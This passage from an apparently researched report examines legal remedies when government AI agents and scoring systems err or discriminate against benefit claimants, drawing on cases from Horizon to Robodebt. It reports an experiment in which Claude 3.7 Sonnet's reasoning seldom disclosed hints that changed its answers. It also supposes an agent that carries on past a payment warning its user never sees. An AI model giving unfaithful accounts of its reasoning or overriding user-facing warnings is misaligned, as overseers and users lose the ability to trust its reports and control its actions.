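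The exemption became costly for claimants when criminals began fitting copying devices to card readers in shops. Most benefit cards had only a magnetic strip, which is easy to copy. A bank customer whose card was copied could lose at most $50 if she reported it in time, but a food benefit claimant could lose a whole month's benefits. In December 2022 Congress let states use federal money to replace stolen food benefits, up to two months' worth at a time and twice a year. Congress let that permission lapse after 20 December 2024, and households whose benefits have been stolen since then have depended on whatever their state offers.

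The states' concern about cost was reasonable, since they do not control the shops' card readers. But they do choose the cards, and chip cards are much harder to copy. Under Regulation E, a bank that issued easily copied cards would have had to pay for the thefts, which would have given it a good reason to replace them. States had less reason to do so because the claimants bore the loss. If a government exempted its agent platform from ordinary payment law, it could likewise have less reason to prevent thefts, because users would bear the losses.

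United States food benefit rules protect claimants better against a machine's mistake than against theft. If a shop's system charges a card twice, the state has to investigate and correct the balance, normally within 10 business days of a complaint. Britain's scam rules do the opposite, protecting customers better against fraud than against mistakes.

### The fine that the agent paid twice

The easiest remedy for the duplicate fine is for the fines office to return the parent's extra 120 euros. Like the Robodebt claimants, she could ask for restitution without proving that anyone was careless, and no one would have to decide whether she consented to the second payment.

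The bank's liability matters if the office is slow to pay or the duplicate caused further loss. If she approved both payments on her phone, the bank owes her nothing. If she had put the office on her trusted list, she could argue that she had agreed to pay only one fine and that the bank should refund the second payment as unauthorised by the end of the next business day. If the second payment had also taken her into overdraft and cost her 8 euros in interest, the bank's refund would have to cover the interest, whereas the office would probably return only the 120 euros. If the bank's own system had duplicated a single order from the agent, the bank would have to put everything right, and her consent would not be at issue.

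With an American bank, her claim would probably fail because she had given the agent access, and she would have to ask the office for the money. If the state had instead collected the fine using the bank details it held for her benefit payments, without her agreement, the payment would be unauthorised. She would then owe nothing if she reported it within 60 days of the statement. The outcome depends on whether she gave the agent permission to pay, which she may have done by ticking a box when she signed up.

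In India, suppose the agent pays the 1,200-rupee fine twice through UPI Circle in January 2027, and the second payment is within the limits. If she reported the second payment within five days and the bank accepts that a fault in the payment system caused it, she gets all 1,200 rupees back. The compensation scheme would pay 1,020 rupees, but only if she had been careless and a fraudster had taken the money.

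Her position would be much worse if the agent had sent the second 120 euros to a stranger, because no public office would have the money. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before she sends a transfer. If the bank skips the check and the money goes to the wrong account, it has to refund her. If it gives the warning and the transfer goes ahead anyway, she generally loses that protection. If the agent received the warning and carried on, she could lose the refund without ever having seen the warning. She would then have to find the stranger, or show that the ministry was responsible for an agent that ignored the warning.

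## Discrimination by a government system

Even if the fines office returns the second 120 euros, the parent can still complain of discrimination. The ministry's system chose her for a check partly because she holds a second nationality, and she could complain of that even if the check had gone smoothly and her payments had never stopped. In most of Europe she would not have to show that an official was careless, but she would have to fit her case into one of two legal categories.

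### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than a person in a comparable position because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. An authority can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. European law almost never allows this defence for direct discrimination.

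American lawyers call the two categories disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires intent, though a rule that openly sorts people by race counts as intentional whatever the motive behind it.

A system that adds risk points for a trait treats people differently because of it. An agent can also discriminate without receiving the trait as data, because other facts stand in for it, such as someone's neighbourhood or the money she sends abroad. An agent that reads letters and payslips also processes the names, birthplaces and languages in them, even if the ministry has deleted the nationality field from its form. Uneven accuracy can have the same effect. An agent that reads foreign payslips less accurately than domestic ones will raise more false alarms about people who have worked abroad.

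### Equal fraud, unequal suspicion

Suppose a ministry pays benefits to 100,000 people. Group A has 80,000 members and group B, whose families came from abroad, has 20,000. In both groups 2 per cent commit fraud, and the system catches half of them. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest claimants in group A and 6 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
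| People committing fraud | 1,600 | 400 |
| Of those, flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Honest claimants | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| Honest claimants wrongly investigated | 1,568 | 1,176 |

Group B makes up a fifth of the claimants but 43 per cent of the honest people under investigation. The ministry could still truthfully say that its system is right about 96 per cent of claimants. If honest people in both groups had faced the same 2.8 per cent risk of being wrongly flagged, the total number wrongly flagged would have been the same, but only 549 of them would have been in group B.

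The ministry has a good argument for some targeting. It found 1,000 people committing fraud in 3,744 investigations, whereas the same number of random checks would have found about 75. That does not justify the gap between the groups. A court applying the test for indirect discrimination would ask whether a version of the system with a smaller gap would have caught nearly as many people.

The gap can also grow if the ministry trains the next version on past flags instead of proven fraud. The current system flags 6.9 per cent of group B and 3 per cent of group A, so the next version would rate group B as more than twice as risky as group A.

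The example is easier than real life because the fraud rates are equal. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that in 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was more likely to wrongly label black defendants as future criminals. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk of rearrest for black and white defendants. Mathematicians then showed that if the underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot give both groups equal false alarm rates and equally reliable scores. Lawmakers have mostly not decided which kind of equality the law requires.

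### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the files with the highest scores. The model used foreign nationality as a risk factor. A separate team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and the office stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' customers.

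A check could ruin a family because of how the office recovered money. Parents had to pay a share of the cost themselves. If a parent had received 10,000 euros and could not document the last 500 euros of her share, the office demanded all 10,000 back. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount. The recovery rule did not mention origin, but it affected only the parents the office chose to check, so a biased choice of files left some of them with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

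The privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), made the first official finding of discrimination. In May 2018 the tax administration still held second-nationality records for more than 1.4 million people, which it should have removed in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It had used nationality data to assess applications, to fight organised fraud and in its automatic risk system. The regulator found the data unnecessary for all three purposes, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

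Public bodies may generally process personal data only as far as their task requires, so the processing was unlawful because it was unnecessary. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the regulator as also calling it "discriminatory and therefore improper". The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance ministry another 3.7 million euros over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list covered more than childcare benefit and broke privacy law in six ways (DutchNews, 2022). An internal investigation had found that the tax office told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as possible signs of fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Dutch privacy fines go to the treasury, so this fine and the earlier one only moved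 public money between state accounts. The publicity probably did more than the fines to change the ministry's behaviour.

These findings concerned the system as a whole, so a parent who wanted a ruling on her own case still had to connect her treatment to her origin. A few dozen people complained to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute. The institute noted that almost half of the parents the state had recognised as victims were born outside the Netherlands. In 2022 its investigators found that the office's methods made parents of foreign origin eight times as likely to be suspected, according to Nextens, a tax publisher. The institute concluded that the evidence was enough to presume indirect discrimination. The office therefore had to prove in each complaint that it had not discriminated, as the Dutch government acknowledged in a letter to parliament.

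The Dutch government (2022) objected that the statistics did not settle the cause. It said that it was unclear whether the institute had allowed enough for who applies for the benefit, and that the office holds no data on ethnicity. The objection has some force, since the right comparison is with other applicants, not the whole population. But once the burden of proof has shifted to the office, missing data hurts the office more than the parent, because the office has the files and chose the method.

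By 2024 the institute had issued six rulings. Ministers argued that the first five had stretched the definition of indirect discrimination, and members of the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) replied that the sixth had also found discrimination. The institute cannot issue binding rulings or award damages, so compensation for the parents had to come from a separate operation.

The institute could hear these complaints only because Dutch equal treatment law forbids distinctions by race in social protection. Most other unilateral government action falls outside the law and the institute's powers, according to Radboud University, which cites a complaint about collecting a passport. The institute might therefore be unable to hear a complaint about an agent that discriminated in issuing documents.

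### Secret models and untested ones

Claimants have won two important cases without proving that a system was biased. The first concerned SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued the state, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

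The state had kept SyRI's risk model secret and used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low income or a migrant background. Without the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk, and they held that against the state. The state did not appeal. The ruling ended the system but gave no money to the people SyRI had flagged.

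British public bodies have a positive duty that claimants can use to challenge untested software. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Ed Bridges challenged a police trial of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him in 2020. The Law Gazette reported that the police had not done enough to make sure that the software had no racial or sex bias.

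Bridges did not have to show that the software misidentified black people or women more often. The manufacturer had refused to share details of its training data on commercial grounds, and the force argued that it could not test data it had not seen. The judges understood the manufacturer's position but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. Goulding (2021) concludes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that an authority cannot meet the duty by relying on a lack of evidence. Goulding worked on the case for Liberty, the campaign group that represented Bridges.

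A British ministry that buys an agent therefore needs a contract that lets it test for bias, or it risks breaking the law however well the agent performs. But the duty governs only how an authority decides, so an authority that studies a disparity properly may still go ahead. The usual remedy is a declaration, and Bridges received one without damages.

### France's benefit scores and Sweden's abandoned model

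The French litigation concerns a score that human inspectors use. The family benefits fund, CNAF, analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and calculates over 13 million scores. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits raise a score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more joined in support in November 2025.

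Inspectors receive files ranked by score. According to CNAF's own figures, set out in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, 28 per cent of people scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 faced a check within twelve months, as did 63 per cent of those scoring above 0.9. CNAF said a check merely required people to answer an inspector's questions. The claimants replied that an inspector can visit the home, question neighbours and count the toothbrushes in the bathroom.

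The main dispute is over how CNAF may use benefit data. CNAF argues that it needs facts such as family situation to calculate what people are owed. The claimants accept that a benefit for lone parents must take account of who is a lone parent. But they argue that using that fact to raise someone's suspicion score treats them worse than others, and that this becomes direct discrimination if a protected trait raises the score. The distinction seems right, because a fact that entitles someone to money is not by itself a reason to suspect them.

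On indirect discrimination, the claimants rely on a CNAF study of all benefit claimants in 2024. It found that recipients of the minimum income, of lone-parent support and of the allowance for disabled children were over-represented among the top 5 per cent of scores. CNAF now disputes the study's reliability. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) also quotes CNAF as arguing that the method tends by design to pick out poorer households and that random checks would simply put different groups under pressure.

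CNAF has a reasonable case for some of this extra checking. Benefits that depend on monthly income produce more errors. Claimants or local offices eventually correct about 90 per cent of underpayments but only 40 per cent of overpayments, according to an ethics committee record from CNAF (2025). But CNAF has difficulty showing that so much extra checking of protected groups is necessary. The Défenseure des droits, the French ombudswoman for rights and equality, told the court in October 2025 that CNAF had neither shown this nor disproved indirect discrimination.

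In January 2026 CNAF published the source code of a new model and began using it. The claimants say the same groups are over-represented among its highest scores, while CNAF said in April that it had designed the model to limit the risk of discrimination. The claimants want the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, and in January they expected a hearing in the spring. They are asking the court to end the scoring but not to award compensation, so a family that inspectors had wrongly pursued would have to bring its own claim.

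Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, gave up its model without a court case. It had used machine learning to select fraud investigations from claims for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2018 a state watchdog concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected this. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the watchdog's data on more than 6,000 people the model had flagged in 2017. Their analysis, published in November 2024, found bias against women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency refused to disclose the code or the model's inputs.

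Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the privacy regulator opened a case in June 2025 and the agency stopped using the model. The regulator then closed the case without ruling on the merits (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). Switching off the system protected parents in future cases but left those already investigated without an official finding to rely on. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) reports signs of ethnic discrimination in the decisions of many government agencies.

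### Does removing the trait cure the problem?

Agencies often answer complaints of bias by saying that their system does not use the trait in question. CNAF leaves out sex and nationality, and its ethics committee has recorded this as evidence against direct discrimination. This defense has merit because anyone who can see the list of variables can check it, and because leaving out the trait prevents the most blatant abuse, which the Dutch office committed. Privacy law also supports leaving it out, since the Dutch regulator objected to the office keeping nationality data at all.

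A model can still disadvantage a group after the variable identifying that group is removed, because other variables may be correlated with it. Most lone parents are women, so a model that raises the scores of lone parents will send inspectors mainly to women even if it has no data on sex. The French claimants argue that targeting lone parents is direct sex discrimination for this reason. Keeping such information from an agent that reads documents is even harder, because a surname or a foreign school certificate can reveal a person's origin without appearing in any list of variables.

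An authority that deletes a protected trait, such as ethnicity, from its data can no longer test for bias. The Dutch benefits office could not say how its checks affected different ethnic groups because it held no data on ethnicity. A better approach is to keep the trait out of the scoring and let a separate team use it, under strict access rules, only to compare error rates between groups. The amended EU AI Act allows this.

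Some researchers argue that a model sometimes needs data on a protected trait to be fair. Suppose gaps in tax records predict fraud among people who have always lived in the country, but only reflect a recent arrival among migrants. A model with data on migrant status could ignore the gaps in migrants' records, while a model without it would keep flagging them. But treating the same record differently according to ethnic origin looks like direct discrimination, even if it helps the minority. It is safer to use a neutral fact that explains the gaps, such as the date a person first registered as a resident.

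### Who can enforce the rules

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers social benefits. Under the directive, a claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the authority must then prove that it did not discriminate. This helps people challenge automated systems, because they may be able to obtain statistics but will rarely see the model.

The other advantage is that organisations can sue. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door company had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, and Belgium's equality body sued without naming any rejected applicant. The EU Court of Justice held that the equality body could win without an identified victim. CNAF argues that the burden of proof shifts only for identified victims, and the French claimants cite *Feryn* in response. A 2024 directive required member states to give equality bodies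 stronger powers by June 2026, including a role in court proceedings.

EU equality directives prohibit discrimination in welfare only on grounds of ethnic origin and sex, because the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. French law also protects people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable, which is why poverty is so prominent in the case against CNAF.

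In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most state benefits. Federal regulations had extended this to policies with a disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving licence test, the Supreme Court held by five to four that private people can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The ruling left the regulations in place, but only federal agencies could enforce them. Unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection either, as the Court had held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

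Federal enforcement then shrank too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact rules, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact regulations. Supporters of the change argue that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to balance outcomes by race, which is itself discrimination. For software, the strongest reply is that models are usually biased without anyone intending it. Under an intent-only rule, an agency could wrongly investigate group B at three times the rate of group A for years without violating Title VI, as long as nobody intended the disparity.

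Some states offer more protection than federal law. A 2003 Illinois law lets people sue state and local government over methods with unequal racial effects, which restores in that state much of the right to sue that *Sandoval* removed.

### When the supplier does the screening

American employment law still allows private disparate-impact claims, and one case has extended liability to a software supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, which argued that it was not the employer.

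In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the disparate-impact claims go ahead because Workday could be the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of a representative. The federal employment statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that the companies had handed their traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. Lin reasoned that employers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing their decisions. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

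The reasoning fits a benefits contractor fairly well, because a ministry that lets a firm's system choose whom to investigate has delegated one of its own functions. But Title VI does not extend liability to agents as the employment statutes do. It applies to recipients of federal assistance, which usually excludes a firm that is paid to supply services to the state. British law is closer to *Mobley*, because the Equality Act makes an agent who discriminates on a principal's behalf liable along with the principal. The firm would still have to count as the ministry's agent, which is more likely if it runs the checks than if it only licenses the software.

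### The parent's second nationality

The parent's claim depends heavily on where she lives. In Britain, the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so adding points for a second nationality is direct discrimination unless legislation authorises it. It is enough that nationality significantly influenced the choice, even if other factors did too. She could sue in a county court and claim for injury to feelings, where awards usually start at around £1,000.

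She might also recover her other losses. Suppose the system selects everyone who scores above 65 for a check, and she scored 71, with 12 of those points coming from her nationality. Without them she would have scored 59, so nobody would have checked her and the agent would not have misread her income record. In *Essa v Laing* (2004) the Court of Appeal held that a victim of direct race discrimination can recover losses that follow directly from it, even if nobody could have foreseen them. The discrimination claim could therefore cover the overdraft interest and the forced move, which she would struggle to recover in negligence.

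In Germany her position is weaker, because the Race Equality Directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality. She would have to argue that penalising a second nationality disadvantages people of particular ethnic origins. The ministry could cite *Jyske Finans* (2017), in which the EU Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender demanded extra identification from customers born outside Europe's free-trade area. She could argue that her case is different if the system gave more points to some nationalities than to others. German social law forbids ethnic discrimination in benefits but creates no separate right to damages, so she would probably do better to claim under the GDPR, following the Dutch regulator's reasoning that using her nationality breached data protection law if the check did not require it.

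In an American state, the use of her second nationality would probably count as intentional discrimination based on national origin. Congress has removed the states' immunity from Title VI claims, so she could sue the state itself for her financial loss. She could not recover for emotional distress, because the Supreme Court excluded such damages under statutes of this kind in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab* (2022). The state could also defeat a damages claim by proving that it would have selected her anyway. This would be easy to prove if she had scored 80, since 68 would still have been above the threshold.

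If the ministry had never recorded her nationality, and the system had selected her because it treats foreign payslips as suspicious, she could still claim indirect discrimination in Britain and Germany with supporting statistics. The ministry would then have to justify its method. In most American states she would have no discrimination claim.

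## Proving what the agent did

Most of the claims described so far depend on facts the parent cannot see. She has the letter that stopped her benefit, her payslips and her bank statements. The ministry, the contractor and the model provider hold nearly everything else, including the figure the agent used, its instructions and any earlier complaints about the same mistake.

In a civil court she normally has to show what the system did, why it was wrong and how it caused her loss, and that her account is more likely than not to be true. To get the benefit restored, she needs little more than a payslip, because a hearing officer can check it against the rules without asking how the agent got its figure. To win damages for carelessness, she has to show how the error arose and who could have prevented it. Even the link to her loss may depend on the ministry's files, since the ministry can argue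 that a caseworker would have stopped the payments anyway.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's government-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in all its branches in 2000. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of those branches. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), from the later High Court litigation, explains that the technology company Fujitsu operated Horizon, held the detailed audit data, and charged for some requests to see that data.

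Every four or five weeks a sub-postmaster had to count the branch's cash and stock and compare them with the amounts Horizon had calculated. If there was less money than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. It could also prosecute without involving the police.

Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington where Horizon showed shortfalls of almost £26,000 in 2004. The Post Office sued him, and he defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that because he had signed the accounts, Castleton had to prove them wrong, which he could hardly do without Fujitsu's data. He lost, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

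In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The trial judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money, so the case depended on whether they trusted the system. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of it. Three years later, the Post Office's own lawyer concluded that the engineer had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

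About 550 sub-postmasters then sued together, and Fraser held two trials on questions common to their claims. After the first, in March 2019, he ruled that the Post Office could not demand money just because Horizon showed a shortfall. It had to investigate fairly and establish that the loss was genuine. Partway through the second trial, which was about the software, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down for apparent bias. He refused, but the application delayed the expert evidence by weeks.

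The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued that a bug serious enough to distort branch accounts would appear often and in many branches, so someone would soon notice it. Fraser called this supposition. One bug had stayed in the system for five years, although a Fujitsu engineer had described its effects as appearing "most weeks". Some errors occurred only when several conditions coincided, such as an outage at a precise moment while the sub-postmaster was working at a particular speed. Such an error affects few people at a time, and each case looks like the user's own mistake.

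Fraser also found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster accepting them. The Post Office had denied this for years. In December 2019 he held that bugs had created false shortfalls many times, and he called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". No single sub-postmaster could have paid for that trial. Parliament later passed a law quashing convictions.

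### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office complained that good prosecutions might fail on technicalities. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repeal, and Parliament agreed, as the Law Gazette recounts. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon computer system.

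Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that a defendant needs little evidence to displace the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove the record reliable beyond reasonable doubt. But a sub-postmaster without Fujitsu's logs had trouble finding even that much evidence.

The presumption may also get too much of the blame. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, apparently nobody ever quoted it in a sub-postmaster's case. Judges may have trusted computers without it. In Parallel Parliament's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner, tells the House of Lords about June Tooby, who defended herself in a case over an earlier Post Office program. When she explained why she thought the computer was wrong, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. If judges think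 this way, repealing the presumption would help defendants less than giving them the logs.

The Ministry of Justice sought views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, objected that the rule would also cover text messages, emails and medical records, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. That limit seems right, because the computer record was nearly the whole case against Misra, whereas an email is usually one piece of evidence among several.

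Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a narrower one. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that Levitt by then seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti*, 2026). He also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that their courts still function.

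Court rules may not be enough, because the computer presumption is judge-made. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because judge-made law decides that. Section 69 by itself would not have guaranteed much scrutiny either. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable.

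An amendment to an earlier bill would have given courts better questions to ask, such as what the operator did to fix errors and whether an independent body had audited the system. It would also have covered civil cases. The 2026 proposals concern criminal trials, so they could help a benefit claimant only if the state prosecuted her.

### Courts that asked to see the formula

When Idaho changed the formula that set personal Medicaid care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, many budgets fell sharply. The claimants' lawyers asked how the formula worked, and the state's health department replied that it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the federal court made the department disclose it. The department had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had gathered to build the formula because they contained mistakes or gaps. In 2016 the judge, Lynn Winmill, held that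 the formula was so unreliable that using it to cut budgets violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Claimants could not have discovered the formula's flaws from their own budget letters.

Houston's teachers won their case without seeing the whole formula used to rate them. Their school district used software from SAS Institute to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and it used the results in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not check the ratings. The teachers' expert had limited access to the code but still could not reproduce the ratings.

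In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith sent the claim about unfair procedure to trial. He reasoned that fair procedure did not require SAS to give up its trade secret, but that a public body should stop using a score for serious decisions if it cannot let people check it. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This reasoning is useful for answering suppliers, who can keep their secrets as long as the agency does not use their product for such decisions.

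Dutch courts have required public authorities to disclose how their software works without being asked. In 2017, environmental groups challenged permits that relied on AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a livestock farm, will deposit on protected nature areas. The groups could see the result but not how AERIUS had reached it. The Council of State held that the ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and on their own initiative, because otherwise the parties would not be on an equal footing in court. The court applied the rule again in 2018, and the Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly that year about automated home valuations for tax. Publishing the assumptions lets an opponent test the method, but it does not by itself show what happened in one person's case.

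In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how a company must explain an automated decision to the person affected. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A complicated formula is not enough. The company must explain which of her data it used and how, and can do so by showing how different data would have changed the result.

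The company does not have to hand over the algorithm itself, according to CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). A ministry could hardly refuse outright after the CJEU ruling. A good answer would let the parent see the mistake at once, such as "the system recorded your monthly pay as 14,400 euros; at 2,400 your benefit would have continued".

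### Why agents are harder to reconstruct

All these cases concerned software with fixed rules, so anyone with the right figures could repeat the calculation, as with Robodebt's averaging. An AI agent may take different steps when given the same request twice, because the model usually selects each piece of its output partly at random from the likely options.

Running the request again is therefore weak evidence of what happened the first time. If an agent misreads a certain kind of payslip 3 per cent of the time, a ministry that repeats the task ten times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no error. Even with a hundred runs, the chance is about 5 per cent. A ministry could truthfully tell a court that it had tested the claimant's payslip ten times and found nothing wrong.

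The model may also have changed by the time she complains. Providers retire old versions, and the ministry cannot rerun them afterward. The agency may change the agent too. Diia.AI's model retrains on users' ratings and comments, according to razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen*. If the ministry tests the retrained version, it learns little about the one that made the mistake.

Several systems may also take part in one transaction. One agent might read the payslip and pass a summary to a second agent, which applies the benefit rules and instructs the payments system. The summary might omit the word "annual" even though each system worked as its supplier intended. Each supplier could then produce a log showing no errors in its own part, and nobody could connect the logs unless every system had recorded the same transaction number.

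Asking the agent to explain itself does not solve this, because a model can give a plausible account of its reasons that leaves out what determined its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An explanation that an agent writes after a complaint deserves less weight than a record the surrounding software made when the agent acted.

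### Six records and one payslip

Such records are simple in principle. The table below lists six, with invented details for the parent's case. A tool call is an agent's request for other software to do something.

| Record | What it establishes | In the parent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The rule the agent had to apply | Stop the benefit if monthly pay exceeds 5,000 euros |
| Authority granted | What the agent could do alone | Stop payments, but not raise a debt without an official |
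| Data read | What information reached the agent | A June payslip showing 2,400 euros for the month and 14,400 for the year so far |
| Tool calls | What the agent did, and when | Entered 14,400 as monthly pay, stopped the benefit and proposed a debt of 2,400 euros |
| Model version | Which model ran, with which settings | A version the provider had introduced nine days earlier |
| Human review | Who checked, and what they saw | An official approved the debt in eight seconds from a summary without the payslip |

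The instruction stated the right rule and the payslip was correct, so neither the benefit rules nor the employer caused the error. In the first tool call, the agent entered the annual total as monthly pay. The model version was nine days old, so the contractor should check whether it had tested that version. The old and new versions also need many runs on the same payslip. If the old version almost never makes the mistake and the new one often does, the contractor has a good argument against the provider. If the contractor hadn't tested the new version, the ministry could ask why the contractor let it stop payments.

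English and American law require the parent to show that an official was careless. The human reviewer seems to fit, but approved only the debt. The parent's overdraft interest and forced move came from the stoppage, which the agent carried out alone. The record of the agent's authority matters more for those losses, because it shows who allowed the agent to stop a family's income without a check. Without these records, the parent would probably have blamed the wrong person.

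An agency also has to keep the records safely and for long enough. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but people usually have years to sue, and the parent spent five months just getting her benefit corrected. Records can also disappear. Baroness Kidron told the Lords about nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Wales whom prosecutors accused of falsifying patient records. Their trial collapsed when it emerged that an engineer fixing a bug had removed the data they had supposedly failed to collect. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English courts' own software that caused evidence to go missing, be overwritten or appear lost.

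In the Horizon case, the operator could alter the accounts it later relied on, which suggests another precaution. An agency can give each log entry a code calculated partly from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. If the agency also sends copies of the codes to an outside body, such as an auditor, neither it nor its contractor can change the log undetected.

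### What governments publish about errors

A mistake would be easier to prove if people knew how common it was. Razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reports that when Diia.AI reached a million users in May 2026, Ukraine's digital ministry published figures on the agent's reach and speed but no error rate and no procedure for appealing the agent's actions. The ministry had not publicly announced an independent audit either. Ukrainians can still complain about an authority under a general law on administrative procedure, but they cannot learn from that law what the agent did.

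The ministry reported that AI closes more than 90 per cent of inquiries to Diia's support service. This measures how often no human had to reply, so a wrong answer would count as a success if the person believed it.

Britain published more about the first trial of GOV.UK Chat. Nearly 70 per cent of users found its answers useful, and the government's digital service admitted that some were wrong. But users' ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy, because people ask when they do not know the answer. It would be more informative to have experts check a random sample of completed cases and report the results separately for each kind of task. Michigan learned how unreliable MiDAS's fraud findings were only when staff reviewed them.

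### Who should have to prove it

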